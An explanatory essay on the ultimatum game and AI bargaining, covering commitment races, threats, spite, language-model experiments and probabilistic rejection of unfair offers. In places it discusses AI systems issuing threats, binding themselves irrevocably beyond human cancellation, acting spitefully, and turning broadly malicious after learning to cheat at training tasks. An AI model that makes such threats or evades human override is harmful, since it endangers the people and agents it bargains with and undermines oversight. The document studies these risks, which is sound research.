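# The ultimatum game in AI bargaining: commitment races, threats, spite and the case for rejecting unfair offers

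## The ultimatum game, credible threats and commitment

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. The responder either accepts the split or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. There is no haggling and no second round. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published an experimental study of the game in 1982, and it has since become a standard tool of experimental economics. Researchers who think about advanced AI use it because it is about the simplest setting in which bargaining can fail even though a deal would benefit both sides. Two AI systems that bargain over money or computing power, for example, may have many such deals available and still reach none because each holds out for a different one.

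Many ordinary bargains work like the ultimatum game. Suppose a boat's owner would sell for anything above $20,000 and a buyer would pay up to $30,000. A sale creates $10,000 of value, and the price determines how they split it. A buyer who bids $21,000 and will otherwise walk away is in effect offering the seller $1 out of every $10.

### Why a responder would accept $1

Suppose $10 is at stake, offers come in whole dollars, and each player cares only about their own money. We can solve the game by backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first. The responder moves last and accepts an offer of $1, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The same reasoning applies to any larger offer, and only an offer of $0 leaves the responder indifferent. The proposer can predict this, so they offer at most $1 and keep the rest.

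A fair split can still be a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The responder's strategy is a rule that covers every possible offer. For example, the responder's rule might be to accept $5 or more and reject anything less, while the proposer offers $5. If the proposer offered $4 instead, the responder would reject it and the proposer would get nothing. Offering $6 would give away a dollar. The responder can't gain by changing the rule either, because the only offer made is $5 and rejecting it would cost them $5. But the same reasoning works with $3 or $9 in place of $5, so the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to prefer the fair split.

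Backward induction is stricter because it also checks the parts of the rule that the players never use. In the $5 equilibrium, the responder never has to reject anything. If the proposer offered $4 instead, a responder who cares only about money would accept, because the alternative is nothing. The threat to reject $4 is therefore not credible. A threat is credible when its target has reason to believe that the other side will carry it out if the target refuses to comply. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect when each player's strategy is still the best choice at every point the game could reach, including the points it never does reach. If the players do not randomise, only the equilibria with offers of $0 and $1 are subgame-perfect.

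### How commitment reverses the roles

The argument so far assumes that the responder decides after seeing the offer. Suppose instead that the responder can first make a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action even if that action will then be against its interest. The responder might hand the decision to a machine that rejects anything under $9, make it impossible to reprogram, and show the proposer how it works. The proposer can now offer $9 and keep $1, or offer less and get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money offers $9, so the responder is in effect the one issuing the ultimatum.

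This depends on who moves first and on what the other side knows. If the proposer doesn't know about the machine, it has no effect on the offer, and if the offer is $5, the machine rejects it and both players get nothing. They also get nothing if the proposer has already irrevocably committed to offering $1. Each side therefore has some reason to bind itself before the other does, which is the worry behind what writers on AI call commitment races.

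An unfair offer withholds a gain, while a threat, in the sense that matters most for AI conflict, makes its target worse off than if the two parties had never met. In the ultimatum game, a responder who insists on $9 is greedy, but the proposer can at worst go home with nothing, as if they had never met. The same is true of a responder who is offered $1. By contrast, an extortionist who demands $5 and will otherwise burn down a $100 shed leaves the owner to lose either $5 or $100. A policy of refusal therefore costs much less against unfair offers than against threats, since the refuser gives up $1 in the first case and the shed in the second. The distinction is not always sharp, because it depends on the baseline. A union that strikes withholds a gain compared with a world in which the firm and workers never met, but imposes a loss compared with the week before the strike.

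Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the responder needs a machine to bind it. On causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best causal consequences. Rejecting a $1 offer that has already been made cannot improve it, so the agent accepts unless something has bound it beforehand. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. If the proposer can predict the responder, a policy of rejecting low offers brings in better ones, and the updateless agent sticks to that policy even when a low offer arrives. Logical decision theory is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The proposer's forecast of the responder is one such place, so the responder treats its answer to a $1 offer as affecting which offer the proposer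 makes. Both approaches get the effect of a commitment without a separate act of binding, but only against a proposer who predicts the responder. Against one who offers $1 to everybody, the responder gives up $1 by rejecting and gains nothing. The two approaches also do not settle on a fair split. If a causal decision theorist proposes and can simulate the responder perfectly, the responder's most profitable policy is to reject everything below $9. When both players use updateless or logical reasoning, neither has an obvious claim to the larger share, so some proponents suggest accepting unfair offers only some of the time.

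People who want to bind themselves must rely on contracts, reputation and temper. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger help people commit, because someone known to fly into a rage over bad offers receives fewer of them. Software may have better ways to commit. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. Such a system could build a successor whose goal is to keep a treaty, so that compliance no longer depends on the original system's later preferences. It could also copy itself and let its counterpart inspect the copies until the counterpart understands which commitments are in place. Either technique would work equally well for committing to a treaty or to a demand for $9.

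How much these abilities would help is uncertain. Clifton points out that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors or examine an opponent's workings. A system that could make itself more transparent might decline to if the work took so long that it fell behind a rival. Some agents may be so complex that inspection wouldn't help, and the only way to learn how willing they are to fight would be to run expensive simulations of them. Even with greater credibility, an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to, and if two agents each credibly demand $9 of the same $10, they get no deal.

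### How people play

People do not play as backward induction predicts. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 studies by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, proposers offered 40% of the sum on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares AI models with that figure and with an overall rejection rate of 16%. Low offers are riskier than that rate suggests, because most proposers don't make them. Responders almost always accept half, and they reject offers more often as the offers shrink. The subjects were mostly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and offers and rejections vary a good deal between cultures.

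Economists usually explain rejections by assuming that responders care about more than their own money. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, a responder who receives *x* while the proposer receives a larger amount *y* has utility *x* − α(*y* − *x*), where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind. With $10 at stake, *y* is 10 − *x*, and the responder rejects whenever *x* is below 10α/(1 + 2α). If α is one half, the cut-off is $2.50, so the responder rejects $2 and accepts $3. This responder's threat to reject $2 is credible without any commitment, because they would still prefer to reject once the offer was made. Spite, an intrinsic motive to frustrate another agent's preferences, can also make rejection attractive. The cut-off stays below $5 however large α gets, so dislike of being behind cannot explain a responder who holds out for $9.

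Dislike of unequal outcomes probably doesn't fully explain why responders reject low offers. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2003 that responders accept the same $2 out of $10 much more readily when they know that the rules kept the proposer from offering more. This pattern looks more like a policy for discouraging stingy proposers than a simple distaste for inequality, although responders need not be thinking in those terms.

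### How language models play

Researchers have now had language models play the ultimatum game many times, usually as both proposer and responder. But if the proposer always offers half, the experiment doesn't show how the responder would answer an offer of a tenth. Bin Tareaf therefore tested twelve small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each offer. In one version, as in the standard game, the responder got nothing for rejecting. In the other, it got 40 points, so a responder maximizing only its own points should reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it.

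Rejection rates varied widely. Qwen3-8B rejected nothing in either version, so it accepted 10 points even when rejecting would have paid 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 9B rejected practically every offer in the ordinary version, where accepting always pays. A sense of fairness doesn't explain this, since a responder who cared about fairness would accept an even split. Only a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model on the list trained in step-by-step reasoning, put its cut-off where the payoffs required. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-14B moved its cut-off part of the way, from 25 to 33, while Qwen2.5-14B moved in the wrong direction, from 33 to 10. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejection paid 40. Human responders conventionally draw the line at roughly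 a third of the sum, which suggests that the model was reproducing the published result and not working from the payoffs.

A larger model did respond to payoffs in a related three-player game. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One copy chose a single final offer, all three voted, and any no vote gave every group a fallback payment. Across 120 offers, the voters passed all 37 that left every group better off than the fallback. The other 83 would each have left one group worse off, and that group's representative vetoed every one. These refusals were credible in the textbook sense, because the fallback paid the vetoing group more than the offer did. The result is less impressive because Ali had screened the model beforehand to check that it rejected losing offers, and showed each voter its own two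 payoffs side by side.

The proposers' behaviour is more surprising, because they knew that the offer needed three yes votes and could see everyone's payoffs. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points, and the second group had asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave 77, 33 and 71, lost the vote, and received 41. With only a reminder of the voting rule, proposers reached a deal in 6 of 60 games. When they also saw a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, they reached a deal in 31 of 60. A credible refusal affects an offer only if the proposer takes it into account, and these proposers often did not.

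There is less evidence on the best-known commercial models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Most of the games ran for ten rounds, which gives a proposer reasons to be generous that the one-shot game lacks, and the frontier models played each pairing only once. In a different game, where a player can pay to punish someone else's unfair split, *Outraged AI* (2025) found that four models punished more often than people did. The models started punishing at the slightest inequality, a split of 16 to 14, and the cost of punishing deterred them less than it deterred people.

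These results are weak evidence about how AI systems would bargain when the stakes are high. The models play for points or imaginary dollars, and the wording of the task can matter as much as the payoffs. Among Bin Tareaf's twelve models, two changed their average offer by almost half the sum when the same information appeared in a different form. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four models on a set of economic games, including the ultimatum game, and found that replacing open-ended answers with multiple choice significantly altered every model's behaviour in about half of the games. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in a version with up to five rounds, and the models nearly always picked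 strategies to match. A deployer's instructions may therefore influence a bargaining agent's refusals more than any disposition the agent starts with. These experiments also gave the responder no way to bind itself before the offer arrived, so they cannot show whether an AI system with that power would use it to demand $9.

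## The case that commitment races and spite could lead AI systems into conflict

Two agents that each credibly demand $9 of the same $10 get nothing. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that even capable agents might not foresee this and ask for less, because an agent can have a reason to commit long before it knows enough to commit wisely. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

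### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. In his sense, a consequentialist chooses only by expected consequences and ignores how its present options came about. When someone threatens it, it asks whether paying costs less than refusing, and gives no weight to the fact that the threatener created the choice. The argument has five steps:

1. A consequentialist will threaten anyone who is likely to yield and unlikely to retaliate.
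2. A consequentialist yields to a credible threat, unless a reputation for yielding would cost it more.
3. Among such agents, whoever binds itself first can dictate terms to those who have yet to decide.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself early, before it has thought much about which commitments are wise.
5. Agents that bind themselves in ignorance of one another may make incompatible demands, meaning demands that no outcome can satisfy together.

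The game of Chicken shows why racing to commit is both tempting and dangerous. Two drivers drive towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Reputation usually limits this. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect the bully to come back, so even a consequentialist child may refuse. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes can be high enough, or the effects on reputation small enough, that yielding is still the better choice. Repeated encounters don't guarantee fair treatment either. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that patient players who meet repeatedly can settle into many different patterns, some of them very lopsided.

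In this argument, "first" refers to the order of events within each agent's reasoning, not to clock time. Suppose that system A, before settling on a demand, predicts that system B will insist on 60% of some resource. A now does best by accepting 40%, so B has in effect moved first, even if nobody will switch B on for another ten years. Fast hardware is therefore no advantage in itself, and skill at predicting others can be a handicap, because the agent that learns of a commitment before making its own gives way. Kokotajlo counts becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the consequences beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless.

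### Objections to the argument

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such foolish commitments before they are wise enough to know better, since waiting means learning what others have committed to and having to adapt. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to take the larger part of a growing pot. Both would gain if they passed for a while, but each wants to take just before the other does. Agents therefore have a reason to hurry, but Kokotajlo grants that they also have a reason to keep thinking, and his argument doesn't establish which reason would usually be stronger.

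Kokotajlo doubts that threats and costly fights would be rare among AI systems just because they are fairly rare among people today. An AI system could adopt a lifelong policy of revenge by editing its own code, whereas few people could adopt one at will, and others might find the AI system's policy easier to believe. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less if a single threat can be devastating, or if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. And people do fight, especially where no authority governs them. Several of these points also help potential victims, though. For example, an agent that can edit its own code can bind itself to refuse threats.

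The remaining objection is that an agent gullible enough to be persuaded to "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments for haste and be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. His caution seems right, because committing early can be the correct choice given what an agent believes at the time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its counterpart until it had made its own commitment. An update within days reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. In any case, refusing to look at rivals shields an agent from pressure but leaves it to commit without knowing what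 will clash. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead denies that capable agents would yield to threats in the first place.

Kokotajlo described his own claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and did not present disaster as the default outcome. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on the problem.

### How two fair-minded agents can clash

AI systems can make incompatible demands without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's most concrete example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the other to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

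Both solutions are rules for choosing one division out of the many that waste nothing. John Nash's rule, from 1950, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is its utility above what it would have with no deal. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule, from 1975, picks the division that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain.

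Suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and each gets a utility of zero if they fail to agree. If A receives a share *x*, A's utility is *x* and B's is √(1 − *x*). B values the first part of its share most, so a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to B as the whole. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two utilities, *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives A 66.7% of the resource. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 1 for both sides, so *x* = √(1 − *x*), and A gets about 61.8%.

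If A commits to Nash's rule and B to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, A insists on 66.7% and B on 38.2%, which adds up to 104.9%. Either side could end the dispute by giving up about 7% of the utility it considers fair, but if both hold out, they both get nothing.

The agents clash only because each holds the rule that favours it. If they swapped rules, A would ask for 61.8% and B for 33.3%, leaving almost 5% unclaimed. Sincere disagreement about fairness is therefore most dangerous when each side's view favours itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that people tend to judge fairness in their own favour and that models trained on human data can pick up human biases.

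Separate development could also give AI systems different bargaining rules. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering from advanced AI, argues this in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. In its example of an ultimatum game, one system proposes a division of territory, and war follows if the other refuses. The responder might refuse because it imitates people who reject unfair offers, because training rewarded such refusals, or because someone committed it to refusing during a commitment race. Training tends to penalise failed deals, so a system should learn to reach agreement with partners like those it trained with, but those may not include systems built elsewhere.

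Human societies provide a rough analogy. Western university students usually offer 42 to 48% of the money in the ultimatum game. In a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%. People also tend to cooperate less in experiments that pair them with someone from another culture, although distrust of strangers could explain this even if both cultures had the same bargaining rules.

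More capable systems may still be unable to reason their way to a common rule, because each candidate rule favours one side. Choosing between rules is itself a bargaining problem, and so is choosing a procedure for making that choice. The Center allows that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to settle on an acceptable rule, but sees no guarantee that training will select for this. It suggests that developers may find agreement easier than their systems would later, because developers don't yet know which rule would favour them.

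### Why an agent might commit too early

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may do this before either learns that the other has. Some illustrative payoffs show why they might. Two flexible agents split 100 points equally, a flexible agent gives a committed one the 60 points it demands, and two committed agents get nothing.

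| Your choice | Other agent is flexible | Other agent has committed to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Commit to 60 | 60 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other agent has committed. Committing yields 60(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 50 − 10*p*. Committing is better whenever *p* is below 1/5. An agent that puts the probability at 10% expects 54 points from committing and 49 from staying flexible, so it commits. If the other agent makes the same estimate, it commits too, and both get nothing.

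The choice is sensitive to the numbers. If each agent lost 100 points in a clash instead of ending with zero, committing would be better only when *p* was below 1/15. Larger demands raise the threshold. If a clash leaves each agent with zero, committing to 90 points is better whenever *p* is below 4/5, because a flexible agent would get only 10 against such a demand. With the original, smaller demands, accurate beliefs can keep clashes rare. If both agents commit one time in five and both know it, neither gains by changing its policy, and they clash in only 1 encounter out of 25. With demands of 90, neither gains by changing its policy when both commit four times in five, and they clash in 16 encounters out of 25.

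Agents could try to avoid conflict by promising to back down. For example, each could demand 60 unless it verifies that the other has committed to an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that such a promise invites higher demands. An agent that knows its counterpart will back down can commit to 60 without risk, leaving the counterpart with 40. An agent that expects this may prefer to make its own demand unconditional.

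Similar agents may have a better way to avoid conflict. Two copies of one model that face the same choice will probably make the same decision, so a copy that is about to commit should expect the other to commit too, and it does better to stay flexible. Hammond and colleagues describe this kind of evidential reasoning as a possible reason for similar AI systems to avoid aggression. Systems from different developers could rely on it less, because their bargaining rules are most likely to differ.

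### Which causes of conflict better technology would remove

Clifton sorts the causes of costly conflict into three groups, following political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states go to war. Conflict is costly in this sense if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome.

Private information is one cause of conflict. A country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give in, and then find that the rival fights. If each side knew the other's strength and determination, they could agree on terms that reflected both and avoid war. But proving its strength may require a country to reveal a secret weapon. AI systems might avoid this problem by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. They could also reveal their strength on condition that the other side commits to a lottery in which each side's odds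 match its chance of winning a war.

Rational agents may also fight because they cannot commit to peace. A country that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack now, since the rival can't make a binding promise to show restraint later. Two countries that both claim an indivisible holy site could draw lots for it, but without a binding promise, the loser would have no reason to honour the draw.

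Even with perfect credibility and transparency, agents would sometimes make commitments without knowing what others had committed to, so some miscoordination would remain. Commitment races cause harm through this kind of miscoordination. Clifton adds that modest improvements in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often. Agents might limit the damage by agreeing beforehand to bargain again under a different procedure if their commitments clash. Safe Pareto improvements are a version of this idea designed to leave every party at least as well off.

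Hammond and colleagues define conflict a little more broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly shared interests that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes overfishing a common lake as well as war. Like Clifton, they are ambivalent about commitment. The ability to make binding promises supports treaties, but it also helps an extortionist who holds a victim's data, because victims are more likely to pay if they trust the promise to restore it.

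Their report also describes a pressure that Kokotajlo's post leaves out. Some commitments are credible only if no human can cancel them, which gives people in a standoff a reason to hand decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Neither case was a commitment race, but both illustrate how hard it can be to stop an automated response in time.

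Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. The second recommendation has the same problem as promising to back down, since a rival may push harder against a commitment it expects to be reopened. Direct evidence is scarce because few AI agents can yet make the relevant kind of binding commitment. The experiments in their report mostly concern other routes to conflict, such as language models that exhaust shared resources or escalate simulated military crises.

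### Spite

Spite may also lead an agent to fight, because it makes the agent mind fighting less. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), define spite to include ill will towards everyone, hostility towards a particular group, and vengefulness, a desire to harm those who seem to have done wrong. The motive has to be intrinsic, so punishing someone only to deter future wrongdoing doesn't count.

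Spite makes conflict less bad for each side because the other side's losses partly compensate for its own. Suppose two agents can divide 100 points peacefully, or fight and end up with 30 each. Agents that care only about their own points would accept any division that gives each of them at least 30, so the range of possible deals is 40 points wide. Now suppose that each agent subtracts half of the other's points from its own. Fighting is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each, and neither will accept less than about 43 points. The range shrinks to about 13 points. It disappears only when each agent cares as much about hurting the other as about helping itself. Moderate spite alone wouldn't make these agents fight, but it leaves much less room for mistakes, private information or conflicting ideas of fairness.

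Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might select for spite. Spite could work as a commitment device, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to bear heavy losses. It could also help directly with the training task, since an agent can win by lowering its rivals' scores if developers keep whichever agent scores highest. An AI could learn spite from people, for instance by imitating someone who retaliates even when it does them no good. Finally, training could teach a useful habit that generalises badly. For example, a harsh punishment policy might deter everyone so well during training that the system never carries it out, so training would never correct its harshness.

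Bad generalisation has come to seem more plausible since 2023. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk points to models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow data or after learning to cheat at their training tasks. It suspects that such training brings out a persona, a set of traits that appeared together in the text the model learned from. The traits it worries about include spitefulness and sadism. It acknowledges that personas might matter less in future systems shaped mainly by heavy optimisation towards a goal.

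The proposed remedies address these causes. Developers could judge agents by their absolute scores instead of their ranking, give them some reward for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove games like Chicken from training, filter vengeful behaviour out of human demonstrations, and search for situations that provoke spite so that training can penalise it. They would also need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, because an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit.

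The main risk of these remedies is that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they regard as less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since competitors may know little about the AI's preferences or may have already made their own commitments. This is in some tension with their account of spite as a commitment device, which works only if others notice the spite and respond to it. Both could be true if agents see more of each other during training than after release. Macé and colleagues also argue that removing spite matters most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and people have less reason to mind if such an AI gets poor deals. They concede that it is uncertain whether developers could reliably shape such an AI's preferences. Overall, they consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

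### Tests of spite in language models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight models a choice between ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. In one version, the options were 5 points for the model and 7 for its peer, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. A model maximizing only its own points would take the first option, since each later option lowers its score, though it lowers the peer's by more. The researchers then told the model whether it was ahead or behind, showed it a choice the peer had supposedly made, and let it revise its answer.

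Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that penalised its peer heavily, even when they left it worse off too. In another version of the game, a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after an aggressive move. Mistral-Small stayed cooperative throughout. But how these choices are classified depends partly on how the models explained them. In one version, Ramamoorthy and colleagues treat the same option as cooperative when Mistral-Small chose it and as possibly competitive when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did. The instructions also presented the game as an evaluation and told each model how it stood against its rival, so some models may have been trying to win a contest. Such behaviour is worrying if developers select agents by rank, but it isn't the same as wanting to harm a rival for its own sake.

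Rejections in the ultimatum game are similarly ambiguous. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) presents a model of human play in which rejections are partly spiteful, but also discusses experiments that found two kinds of people who reject many offers. Some give generously in the dictator game, where one player alone decides the split, while others give nothing. A researcher who saw only their rejections couldn't tell them apart. The same ambiguity applies to the models that punished unfair splits in *Outraged AI*.

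Evidence of revenge is weaker. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) put language models in a game where players contribute to a common pool and can then pay to punish one another. Some models punished the more generous contributors. People sometimes do this too, and in people it can be a form of retaliation. But the punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size, so the models were probably not retaliating for the previous round.

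None of these experiments tests whether spite learned in one setting carries over to another. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes work at the Center on Long-Term Risk designed to test this. The researchers train a model to act spitefully in simple scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then look for spite elsewhere. In a variant, they train the model only to help a spiteful user, then check whether it acts spitefully when no such user is instructing it.

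## The case for AI agents that reject unfair offers

Committing early to a large demand helps an agent only if others give in, so one remedy for commitment races is to build agents that don't. The simplest accepts $5 or more out of $10 and rejects anything less, which works until two agents disagree slightly about what is fair. If the responder believes they deserve $5.01 and the proposer won't go above $5, both get nothing because of a one-cent disagreement. Yudkowsky has proposed a more forgiving rule, under which an agent accepts unfair offers quite often, but not often enough to make them profitable.

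### How probabilistic rejection works

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes an early version of the idea that does not rely on chance. Two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent might hold out for a deal that gives it 14 points and the second agent 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because nobody would offer a better deal to an agent known to accept this one.

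But the first agent may sincerely believe that 13 points for itself and 11 for the other is fair. Yudkowsky would then let them settle on 11 and 10. The first agent gets less than the 12 points it would have got from an even split, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it is owed. An agent can safely accept an unfair deal as long as the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

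Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, suggested giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. If a proposer thinks $6 for themselves and $4 for the responder is fair, while the responder favours $5 each, the proposer gets $5, the responder gets $4, and neither gets the remaining $1. Exaggerating your own fair share neither raises nor lowers what you get, so even a slightly spiteful agent would do it to reduce the other's share. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent gets less the further from an even split it insists on going, which is enough to deter mild spite.

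In the ultimatum game, the responder can't propose a deal that is a little worse for both sides, but accepting or rejecting at random can have the same effect on average. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a responder who considers $5 each fair. If the proposer keeps *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, this responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*d*. The proposer then expects slightly less than *d* × 5/*d* = $5, so it never gains by keeping more than $5. The table shows the limiting case, in which the probability of acceptance is exactly 5/*d*.

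| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder who accepted more often than this would make unfair offers more profitable than fair ones. Accepting less often also deters unfair offers, but more deals fail. For example, if a responder accepted with a probability equal to the share on offer, an even split would still be the proposer's best choice, but the responder would turn down half of all fair offers.

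Under Yudkowsky's rule, the one-cent disagreement costs the two sides about 2 cents on average instead of $10. The rule also helps when agents sincerely favour different bargaining rules. In the earlier example, A follows Nash's rule and demands 66.7% of a resource, while B follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's and thinks A deserves 61.8%. If B accepts with a probability just under 61.8/66.7, the two reach a deal about 93% of the time.

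The online novel *Planecrash* presents the rule as a lesson for children dividing 12 sweets. They learn to accept a 7–5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7, and to leave a slightly larger margin when the split is more uneven. They also learn that a rejection isn't revenge, because the other child may have made an honest mistake about what was fair.

The rule works for proposers too. If a responder uses a machine that rejects anything under $9, the proposer can offer $9 slightly less than five times in nine and offer less the rest of the time. The responder then averages less than $5, so using the machine was a mistake.

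How far below 5/*d* the probability should be depends on how often other responders accept. Suppose you accept $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. Yudkowsky points out that if more than 1 in 14 responders accept such offers 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell you apart from them does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering everyone $5. You would have to reject more often to prevent this. If more than five in nine responders always accepted $1, offering $1 would pay even if everyone else always refused.

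People reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In the human data he discusses, lowering the offer by a dollar reduced the proposer's average earnings by about 80 cents, whereas under his rule the reduction could be a few cents. Harsher rejection makes sense if some people are easy to exploit, which may help explain the difference.

The rule also requires the responder to follow through on a random rejection. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee of a financial technology company recounts how they told their boss the probability that they would stay after each possible performance rating. It was 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and declined an offer to make it verifiable.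 If the stakes had been higher, the boss might have worried that the employee would ignore an inconvenient roll. An AI system could use a source of randomness that both sides can check, but it would still need to show that it will obey the result.

### Chicken and threats

Mikhail Samin defends the rule as a general response to ultimatums and threats, and applies it to the game of Chicken. In his example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 points, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if they crash, each loses 100. The fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 points on average.

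If the other driver has committed to going straight, you can swerve with probability *p*. The other driver then expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) points, which is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If you swerve 97% of the time, the other driver gets 1.85 points on average, so they would have done better to accept the coin toss.

In the other 3% of cases, both drivers lose 100 points. You lose about 4 points on average, compared with 1 if you always swerved and 100 if you never did. If the crash were ten times as bad, you would need to refuse to swerve only about 0.3% of the time, so your average loss would hardly change. But if the crash stands for a war between powerful AI systems, even a 0.3% chance is alarming.

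Chicken is a favourable case because a crash hurts the aggressor as much as the victim. Carrying out many other threats hurts the threatener much less. The following calculation, which is not Samin's, extends his principle to those threats. The threatener gains *g* if the target yields and loses *c* by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If the target yields with probability *p*, the threatener's expected gain is *gp* − *c*(1 − *p*), so the threat is unprofitable only if *p* is below *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* is 100 and *c* is 1, the target must yield less than 1% of the time.

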